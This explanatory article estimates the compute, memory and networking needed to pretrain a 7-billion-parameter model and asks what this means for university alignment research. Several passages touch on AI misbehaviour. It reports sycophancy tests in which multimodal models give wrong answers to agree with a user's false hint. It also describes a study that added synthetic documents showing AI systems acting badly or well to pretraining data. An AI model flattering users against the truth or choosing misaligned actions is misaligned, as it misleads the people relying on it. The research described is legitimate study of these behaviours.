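# The compute cost of pretraining large multimodal models from scratch, and what it means for academic alignment research

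## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the kinds of question alignment researchers ask

A large multimodal model is a computer program that takes in text and images (some also take sound or video) and typically replies in text. It gains its abilities through training, in which developers run enormous quantities of text and pictures through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the network to improve its predictions. Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the one that uses the most computing power. Alignment research studies how to make AI models pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Companies and university groups both do a good deal of this research, but the university groups have far less computing power. Whether they can study pretraining itself, or only models that others have pretrained, depends largely on how much computing power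 a pretraining run takes.

### From random weights to an assistant

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. The weights and a few similar quantities are the network's parameters, the values that training sets. Seven billion parameters is a common size for an openly released model. A model of that size is small by the standards of 2026, and a single specialised chip can run it.

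Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is noise. Pretraining from scratch means training the model from that point on a large general corpus, without reusing components from an earlier model.

Models process text in units called tokens. A token is a piece of a word or, often, a whole short word. In a multimodal model, it can also be a patch or code representing part of an image. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 English words, so a 90,000-word novel comes to about 120,000 tokens.

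Pretraining a language model consists of one exercise, repeated. The network receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up which token did come next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is large when the network gave that token a low probability. Over a text of *T* tokens the loss is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

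where $x_t$ is the token at position *t*. A probability of one half for the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each of them about the same chance and so starts near 11.5. The algorithm then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. That is one training step, and a run has a hundred thousand of them or many more. Grammar, facts and some ability to reason emerge along the way, because all of them help with prediction.

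Olmo 3, a text-only family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI and several universities, illustrates the order and relative size of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the equivalent of some fifty million novels, followed by midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The 7-billion-parameter version was then trained on a further 50 billion tokens, rich in long documents, so that it could handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may well follow a user's question with another question.

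Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with some of the general corpus. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also treats it as a separate stage. When estimating cost, it is simpler to count midtraining as a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected data mixture, since it usually still uses next-token prediction and still produces a base model.

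Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make answers like the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the good ones, based on human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Ettinger and colleagues used versions of all three on Olmo 3 and made several models from the same base: one that writes out its reasoning before it answers, one that answers directly, and a set trained with reinforcement learning without the first two steps.

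Every stage of training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during or at the end of training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training from it. This is called fine-tuning if the dataset is comparatively small, regardless of who does it or why. Training the model further as in pretraining, on billions of new tokens, is called continued pretraining.

What researchers can do with a model therefore depends on which checkpoints its developer releases. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Some companies offer access only through a paid interface. Others, such as the makers of Llama and Qwen, publish the finished weights of their "open-weight" models but disclose little about the data. A few projects also publish the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. These include Olmo 3 and the paper's own 3-billion-parameter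 model, which has a checkpoint for every 5,000 training steps.

### Measuring the work

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Researchers count training compute in FLOPs and chip speed in FLOPs per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that many research groups still use, has a peak speed of about a thousand trillion FLOPs per second in the number format common in training. A person doing one operation a second on a calculator would need around thirty million years to do as many operations as the chip can do in one second.

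The H100 is an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) that performs many calculations at once. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, developers of the leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months.

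An accelerator-day is one accelerator in use for 24 hours, so ten chips running for three days and thirty chips running for one day both use thirty accelerator-days. Ten thousand accelerator-days would occupy a single chip for 27 years. A count of accelerator-days means little without the name of the chip, because an H100 does more arithmetic in a day than its predecessor, the A100.

### Adding images

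A model is multimodal if it can process more than one kind of data. It usually processes an image by cutting it into small square patches and converting each patch, directly or through another network, into a list of numbers of the same form as those that represent a piece of text. The model then treats the patches and the text as tokens in one sequence.

Most multimodal models are built by late fusion, which uses a small connecting layer to join a pretrained language model to a pretrained vision encoder (a separate network that turns images into informative numbers). *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach, typically followed by continued training on image and text data. In the version with the least training, described in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), only the connecting layer is trained, and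 the weights of the language model and encoder stay fixed. This keeps training simple, but the encoder cannot adapt to the language task.

Native multimodal pretraining trains one model on text and images together from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a form in which image patches and text tokens alternate in the same sequence, and the network still predicts the next token, but the loss is counted only on the text. "Late fusion" more commonly refers to a model built from at least two earlier pretraining runs, which somebody else has usually paid for. The language half of such a model has already learned whatever it learned from text before it is trained with images. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for the layout of the network, which a developer can also train from random weights.

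### What a model does, and how it came to do it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside research, says its Alignment Project aims to ensure that powerful AI systems reliably act as we intend them to. Definitions of alignment differ mainly over who "we" are and what counts as intending. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning a system with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, which can differ. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrow definition, an AI system that is trying to do what a human wants it to do, and sets aside whose wants should count. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the work into forward alignment, which makes systems aligned through training, and backward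 alignment, which gathers evidence on whether they are aligned and governs their use.

Another division matters more for the cost of research. Some questions are about a finished model, such as whether it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *PENDULUM* (2025), a test of sycophancy in multimodal models, includes a picture of three soccer players. Two models count the players correctly when the user asks how many there are, but both answer two when the user adds a false hint that there are two. To run this test, a researcher needs the models, some pictures and some questions. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) also tested finished models, using nine with open weights. They blanked out the image that went with each question, then measured whether the model detected that the image was blank, whether its output depended on the image,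 and whether it gave a definite answer anyway. Two people, one at a university and one working independently, could do this study because they used the models without changing them.

Other questions concern how a model came to behave as it does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ask whether the text about AI in a pretraining corpus, from science fiction about murderous computers to technical papers on deceptive models, affects how the finished model behaves as an AI assistant. Testing one released model cannot answer this, because it does not show how the model would have behaved if it had been pretrained on different text. Comparing two companies' models does not help much either, because they differ in many other ways.

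Tice and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on different data. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most of the material about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly (in one model's corpus) or well (in the other's). They tested all four on the same 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned course of action. The team could start from an existing checkpoint for the ordinary-text model, but needed a separate pretraining run for each of the other three.

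In what *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) calls a controlled pretraining experiment, researchers train models from scratch and change one thing, whether the data, the network architecture or the training objective, to isolate its effect.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment researchers need to know how data shapes a model, because most alignment methods work by shaping the data it trains on. Testing the finished model is not enough, they argue, because two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways, and may then behave differently on inputs unlike any in that data. Tests sample only some of those inputs. They consider the objections that such understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable, and reply that nobody should expect to handle a dangerous technology safely on shallow empirical knowledge.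 That is a judgement about prudence, and reasonable people could weigh it differently. The argument also does not establish that the work has to be done on models with 7 billion parameters. Some of the experiments they cite used small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models).

Some questions about how a behaviour forms can also be answered without a new pretraining run. Researchers may be able to find when a behaviour first appears by testing released intermediate checkpoints. If they suspect that post-training causes it, they can start from a base model and repeat only the post-training. They need an expensive new pretraining run when they want to vary something in pretraining itself and nobody has released two models that differ only in that respect.

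Academics describe this case as a real constraint. Bordt and Pawelczyk, of the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, write that the computing power required severely limits pretraining experiments, and that what a single project can expect to learn often does not justify training a general-purpose model. Qin and colleagues describe a paradox in which companies have the computing power but also commercial reasons not to publish, while universities are free to publish but lack the computing power. Both papers make these claims while introducing their own way around the problem, so the claims are testimony more than measurement. Rough figures are consistent with them, though. Pretraining a model of about 7 billion parameters takes at least hundreds of accelerator-days, and about ten thousand for one that was competitive in 2025, while most university groups have between one and eight accelerators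 for days or weeks at a time.

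## How parameters and training tokens turn into accelerator-days

Training a 7-billion-parameter model can take anywhere from hundreds of accelerator-days to ten thousand, depending mostly on the number of training tokens. Model size and token count determine the number of FLOPs, and dividing that by the chip's speed gives the number of accelerator-days.

### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer comes from its weights. For each token, every weight takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so it needs about 33.6 million FLOPs per token. For a model with *N* parameters, the forward pass (the computation that produces a prediction) takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token.

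Training also needs a backward pass, the step that works out which way to move each weight. It runs through the layers in reverse order and does two calculations at each one. One finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights. The other finds how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, because the preceding layer produced those inputs and its own calculation starts from that result. Each calculation again takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 4*N* FLOPs per token for the backward pass and 6*N* for the two passes together. Over *D* training tokens, the total is

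$$C \approx 6ND$$

This estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is still the usual one. Wu and colleagues apply it unchanged to models they train from scratch on text and images.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from earlier tokens, as the one sizeable omission from 6*ND*. Comparing tokens uses no weights, so *N* does not reflect it, and the arithmetic per token grows with the length of the sequence. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, attention adds a fraction *n*/(12*d*) to the arithmetic, where *n* is the number of tokens in the sequence and *d* is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. A model as wide as Olmo 3 7B (4,096) that trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens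 would need about a sixth more FLOPs than 6*ND*. Some researchers count twice as much arithmetic for attention. With sequences of 65,000 tokens, full attention in every layer would take more arithmetic than all the weights together, which is one reason Ettinger and colleagues let three out of every four layers in Olmo 3 look back only 4,096 tokens.

### From FLOPs to days

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOPs per second that it could do if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

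$$\text{accelerator-days} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 86{,}400}$$

Suppose a group trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens. The run needs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOPs per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a day, so the run takes about 170 H100-days. The older A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOPs per second, so the same run takes about 545 A100-days at the same utilisation.

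Eight H100s would finish in three weeks. A single A100 would need eighteen months, and at that length waiting for a better chip starts to make sense. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that any run longer than 14 or 15 months would achieve less than one started later with better hardware and algorithms. In its model, the best length for a run is one divided by the combined yearly rate of improvement, about 0.28 for hardware plus 0.54 for algorithms, which gives 1.2 years. The figure is rough because the rate for algorithms comes from computer vision in the 2010s, and because the model assumes a developer who buys chips to meet a deadline, unlike a university group that already owns its A100. Still, a group cannot make up for a shortage of chips indefinitely by running them for longer.

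### Why utilisation is well below 100 per cent

Chips reach their peak speed only while they multiply large matrices without pause. In a real run, they also wait for data from memory and results from other chips. The Allen Institute for AI's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports a training speed of about 1,800 tokens per second on each H100, a utilisation of roughly 38 per cent of peak speed.

The account also describes what slowed the run. A job spread over many machines goes at the pace of the slowest one, so a few slow machines that reported no errors held up all the others. Neighbouring processes were far apart on the network until the team rearranged them. At one point 1,024 processes were uploading checkpoints at once and clogged the network so badly that training made very little progress. Saving less often and limiting the upload speed raised overall throughput by 30 per cent. A newer version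 of the training software, which let the team divide the model among smaller groups of chips, added about another 20 per cent. Google's engineers helped the team with much of this. A run on eight chips in one machine avoids most of the network trouble, but a small group using several machines has to find such faults itself.

Developers do not all count the same FLOPs when they report utilisation. Ettinger and colleagues report 7,700 tokens per second on each H100 for Olmo 3 7B, which they put at 43 per cent utilisation. Multiplying 7,700 by 6*N* gives only about 33 per cent of the chip's peak, so their figure must include arithmetic that 6*ND* omits, most likely attention. Combining 6*ND* with the reported 43 per cent therefore underestimates the training time by about a quarter. Where a developer has published the measured tokens per second, dividing the number of tokens by that speed is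 safer.

Utilisation also does not capture time when the run is stopped. Ai2 notes that the usual measure missed the checkpoint problem, which showed up only as a gap between the momentary speed and the average speed since the start of the job.

### Twenty tokens per parameter, and why developers use a thousand

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from research on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

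Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which developers normally reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run, so they measured shorter runs while the learning rate was still high, which made those models look worse than they needed to. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points to another cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters of the vocabulary table out of *N*, distorting the count for small models.

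Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with *N* is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with *D* is the penalty for too little data. With the compute fixed, *D* equals *C*/6*N*, so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where

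$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

which is the point at which moving a little compute from data to size, or back, no longer helps. If α and β are equal, *D*/*N* comes to $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the two exponents do come out roughly equal in practice. With α at about 0.35 and *B* at about 2.85 times *A*, the ratio is 20.

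To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, against 60 per cent for Gopher. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb, though. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, cites a finding that better data lowers the best ratio.

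Compute-optimal training gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays each time somebody uses the model. Each token then takes about 2*N* FLOPs, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore overtrain, choosing a smaller model than the rule suggests and training it on far more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation to models that try each problem many times. Using 106 checkpoints of up to 901 million parameters, it found that the best choice becomes a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and further training runs confirmed this. Overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, but they kept their advantage afterwards.

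Current practice is far from the rule. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the published figures for 257 base models. Among dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. The table applies the two formulas to a 7-billion-parameter model at 40 per cent utilisation.

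| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOPs | H100-days | A100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 billion (the compute-optimal rule) | 20 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 170 | 545 |
| 1 trillion | 143 | 4.2 × 10²² | 1,230 | 3,900 |
| 4 trillion (as for OLMo 2 7B) | 571 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4,900 | 15,600 |
| 5.93 trillion (as for Olmo 3 7B) | 847 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 7,300 | 23,100 |
| 7.3 trillion (the median ratio) | 1,040 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 8,900 | 28,400 |

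"Hundreds of accelerator-days", the low end of the range, is enough to train a model on about a fiftieth of the data now normal for its size. Such a model may be good enough for comparing two training corpora, but it will be clearly weaker than the 7-billion-parameter models that people use. The estimates in the upper rows of the range are slightly too low. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues measured, training on 5.93 trillion tokens takes about 8,900 H100-days instead of 7,300, excluding midtraining, post-training and preliminary experiments.

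### Newer chips and different architectures

Olmo Hybrid, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, is a useful case because its developers changed both the chip and the architecture. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained it on about 6 trillion tokens with 512 chips (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). They started on H100s and switched roughly halfway through to B200s, the next generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Lambda, the cloud company that supplied the B200s, reports in *Open model, open metrics* that the B200 part of the run covered 3 trillion tokens in 6.19 days, with the chips training for 97 per cent of the time. This comes to about 3,170 B200-days, at nearly 11,000 tokens per second on each chip.

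In a short test before the run, Merrill and colleagues measured 8,200 tokens per second on each H100. The B200s were therefore about a third faster in practice, although Nvidia rates their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic at more than twice that of the H100. The comparison is approximate because the H100 speed comes from a brief test on 128 chips and the B200 speed from a week on 512. The seven days of training in Lambda's headline cover only half of the tokens. At the tested speed, the other half would have taken about 4,200 H100-days, for a pretraining total of about 7,400 accelerator-days across both kinds of chip.

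The new architecture probably saved more accelerator-days than the new chip did. In three out of every four layers, Merrill and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent component that keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back over earlier tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 7B with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer. The two models process tokens at almost the same speed, so training on fewer tokens also takes fewer accelerator-days. Some of the gain may come from the better data mixture and different learning-rate schedule that the team also used, but they found the same advantage in smaller, fully controlled experiments. Before midtraining, Olmo Hybrid was about 2 points worse than Olmo 3 on code and on general question answering.

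A mixture-of-experts model also saves arithmetic, by dividing many of its weights into groups, called experts, and sending each token through only a few of them. The *N* in 6*ND* is then the number of active parameters, those that each token uses, which is how Wu and colleagues count it. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano V3, for example, has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Training it takes around a tenth as many FLOPs per token as training a dense model with 30 billion parameters, and fewer than half as many as a dense model with 7 billion. The comparison with the 30-billion-parameter model overstates the benefit, because a mixture-of-experts model is usually weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The chips also have to hold all 30 billion parameters in memory, which is difficult for a group with only a few chips.

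Compute savings can depend heavily on what researchers hold fixed. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, a design that feeds the model's final internal state for each token into its input for the next. In models of up to 778 million parameters, with model size held fixed, it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by as much as 48 per cent, with the largest savings in heavily overtrained models. When they allowed the size to vary, using the same FLOPs to train a slightly larger ordinary transformer gave a lower loss every time. Latent feedback is therefore much more attractive to a company that wants a small model to serve to users than to a group that only wants to spend less on training.

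### Shorter numbers

Chips multiply numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits, so developers have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic for parts of training and are now trying 4-bit. The B200 and related chips have built-in support for a 4-bit format called NVFP4, in which each number has at most sixteen possible values and every group of sixteen numbers shares a scaling factor. If the rounding errors in the backward pass are biased in one direction, they build up over thousands of steps and move the weights the wrong way. Most methods therefore round up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the errors average to zero.

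*Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with less than half the error of ordinary random rounding. Its code runs individual matrix operations up to 4.2 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. A whole training step of a 7.1-billion-parameter model on eight B200s runs 1.59 times as fast, because much of each step is spent on other work.

The evidence that 4-bit training preserves model quality is encouraging but incomplete. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens had a loss close to that of an 8-bit run, with a slight divergence near the end. Panferov and colleagues think earlier 4-bit methods lose noticeable accuracy, but they tested the accuracy of their own method only on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods on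 medium-sized language models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for other kinds of data, so a group training on images would be taking a risk. A100s and H100s do not support the format, so groups using those chips get no speed-up from it.

### Better optimisers

The optimiser is the part of the training program that sets how far each weight moves after the backward pass. AdamW, the standard choice, adjusts each weight separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon treat a layer's weights as a single matrix and adjust them together. Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

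In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning all of them. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many claims of larger speedups relied on a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. This may be the more useful result for a small group, since it requires only tuning runs.

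Muon does somewhat better in other measurements at larger sizes. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW in models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a speed-up of 20 to 30 per cent for a modified version at 1.2 billion parameters, with the gap widening during training. The same version also reached a lower final loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. When *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the two optimisers on Nemotron Nano V3 over 3 trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss even while processing two or three times as many tokens in each step, which helps a developer spread a run over more chips. Large developers seem convinced, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*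 (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon.

However, training on fewer tokens does not always take less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the optimisers on small models and a single accelerator, which is closer to a university group's conditions. Muon always did better with the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on the language models in the same amount of time, because the standard implementation of Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues put this overhead at under 10 per cent with a good implementation.

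### How far the savings could go together

Researchers measured these gains separately and on different models, so multiplying them together gives an optimistic estimate. At the speed of Lambda's B200s, 5.93 trillion tokens would take about 6,300 B200-days. A 35 per cent saving from the architecture, a factor of 1.59 from 4-bit arithmetic and a factor of 1.2 from the optimiser would bring this down to about 2,100, or roughly nine months on eight B200s. With only the newer chip and 4-bit arithmetic, the compute-optimal run on 140 billion tokens would take a little over 90 B200-days, or under two weeks on eight B200s.

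## Fitting a 7B training run onto university machines

A single A100 is fast enough to finish a compute-optimal run of a 7-billion-parameter model in about eighteen months, but the run would crash at the first training step because training needs more memory than the chip has. Researchers have several ways around this, most of which slow training down.

### Counting the memory

A finished model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and runs on a gaming card. Training adds three more sets of numbers. The backward pass produces one number for every weight, called its gradient, which takes another 2 bytes. Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. Most training programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because a single step often moves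 a weight by less than a 16-bit number can register. The total is

$$(2 + 2 + 8 + 4) \text{ bytes} \times 7 \times 10^9 = 112 \text{ GB}$$

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives a total of 140 GB for a 7B model when the program also accumulates gradients in 32-bit precision. Cards common in universities have less memory: 24 GB on an RTX 3090 gaming card, 48 GB on an A6000 workstation card, and 80 GB on an H100 or the larger version of the A100.

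Activations come on top of this. They are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass needs again. Hugging Face estimates their size in bytes as

$$L \cdot s \cdot b \cdot h \left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right)$$

for a model with *L* layers, width *h* and *a* attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) that processes *b* sequences of *s* tokens at once. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads, which is typical of a 7B model, one sequence of 2,048 tokens takes 31 GB. About 70 per cent of that comes from attention. Modern attention code recalculates those values instead of storing them, which leaves about 9 GB per sequence. A training step may use a thousand sequences, or 9 terabytes of activations.

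### Four remedies

Gradient accumulation avoids holding all 9 terabytes in memory at once. The program runs the forward and backward passes on a few sequences at a time, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only after the whole batch. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but chips multiply large matrices more efficiently than small ones, so a group that can fit only one or two sequences at a time loses some speed.

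Activation recomputation keeps a few of the activations and recalculates the rest when the backward pass reaches them. Many papers call it activation checkpointing, although it is unrelated to saved copies of a model. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) explains that full recomputation repeats the whole forward pass. This raises compute by a third, from the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter to 8. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) measured a similar overhead in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. Training a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, they reached 42.1 per cent utilisation with recomputation and 54.2 per cent after avoiding most of it.

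In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on different sequences. Sharding removes this duplication by having each GPU store only a part of the model and fetch the rest when it needs it. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, describes three stages. On eight GPUs, dividing up the optimiser's averages and the master copy reduces the 112 GB to 38.5 GB per GPU. Dividing the gradients as well brings it to about 26 GB, and dividing the weights too brings it to 14 GB. According to *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), the first stage doesn't increase the amount of data the GPUs exchange. Dividing the gradients requires extra communication when the program also uses gradient accumulation. Dividing the weights always requires it, because each GPU has to fetch every layer shortly before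 using it.

Offloading moves data to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than a GPU's own but connected to the GPU by a slow link. An H100 reads its own memory at 3.3 TB per second. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical speed of a common link to system memory at about 26 GB per second, so fetching 14 GB of weights takes about half a second. An A100 at 40 per cent utilisation can do the forward pass for roughly 4,800 tokens in that time. With fewer tokens to process, it spends part of that time idle.

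### Connections between GPUs and between machines

Even ordinary data-parallel training requires the GPUs to average their gradients after each step. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the standard formula, in which each of *N* GPUs sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradients. For a 7B model on sixteen GPUs, this is about 26 GB. Sending that much takes a fraction of a second inside a data-centre machine, where H100s exchange data at up to 900 GB per second, but 21 seconds between two machines joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet. Sixteen A100s at 40 per cent utilisation take about 43 seconds to compute a step of 2 million tokens, so a slow network could lengthen training by about half unless the program communicates and calculates at the same time.

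Dividing the weights between those two machines would be far worse. The GPUs would have to collect the weights for both the forward and the backward pass of every small group of sequences. With four sequences per GPU at a time, they would transfer 420 GB per step, which would take more than five minutes for 43 seconds of arithmetic. A specialised 200-gigabit network would take about 17 seconds, and a good program can overlap most of that with the arithmetic. Splitting individual layers between GPUs requires the most communication, and Foreman advises doing it only within a single machine.

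Links between GPUs can also slow training within a single machine. Recent gaming cards cannot send data directly to each other and must pass it through system memory. Schultheis and Alistarh wrote their own communication code for four RTX 4090s, which raised the training speed of a 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. The same code made little difference on four L40S professional cards, which can communicate directly.

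### A benchmark on academic hardware

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how well these remedies work on the GPUs academics have in *$100K or 100 Days*. They tested nine models: five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters; the older language model RoBERTa; the recurrent model Mamba; and two image classifiers, ConvNeXt and ViT. They ran each model on one, two, four and eight GPUs of four types: the RTX 3090, A6000, A100 and H100. Every run stayed within one machine, the same limit faced by the 41 per cent of academics in their survey who could not spread a job over several machines.

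Their program tested as many as 22 combinations of recomputation, sharding and offloading, always together with methods that add speed without a trade-off, such as compiling the code. For each combination, it found the largest batch that fitted in memory. After a warm-up, it timed three forward and backward passes and three weight updates, then scaled the result up to the length of the model's original training run. The team tested nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

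The Pythia models trained 4.3 times as fast on average with the best settings as with the default ones. The two largest models did not fit on any of the machines with default settings, but with the best settings every model fitted on any machine with at least two GPUs. The best combination of memory-saving methods was 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a group that picks a combination without testing can easily double its training time. Some of these methods made training faster because the memory they freed allowed larger batches.

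Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated training times from FLOPs and the chips' rated speeds, but training with the default settings took six times as long. The estimates assumed 100 per cent utilisation, so the untuned code used about 17 per cent of the chips' rated speed. An estimate that assumed 40 per cent would still have been too low by a factor of about 2.4, which is a serious error for anyone who intends to run default settings.

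For Pythia-6.9B, the projected training times in days were as follows.

| GPU | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | does not fit | 7,157 | 1,769 | 1,250 |
| A6000 (48 GB) | does not fit | 1,110 | 819 | 264 |
| A100 (80 GB) | does not fit | 488 | 170 | 77 |
| H100 (80 GB) | does not fit | 220 | 69 | 32 |

Eight RTX 3090s take sixteen times as long as eight A100s, although an A100's rated speed is only 4.4 times as high. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from having to fit the model into 24 GB cards and from slower links. The fastest setting on eight A100s split only the optimiser's data across the cards and processed four sequences at a time, without recomputation or offloading. By the counts above, this needs about 75 of each card's 80 GB.

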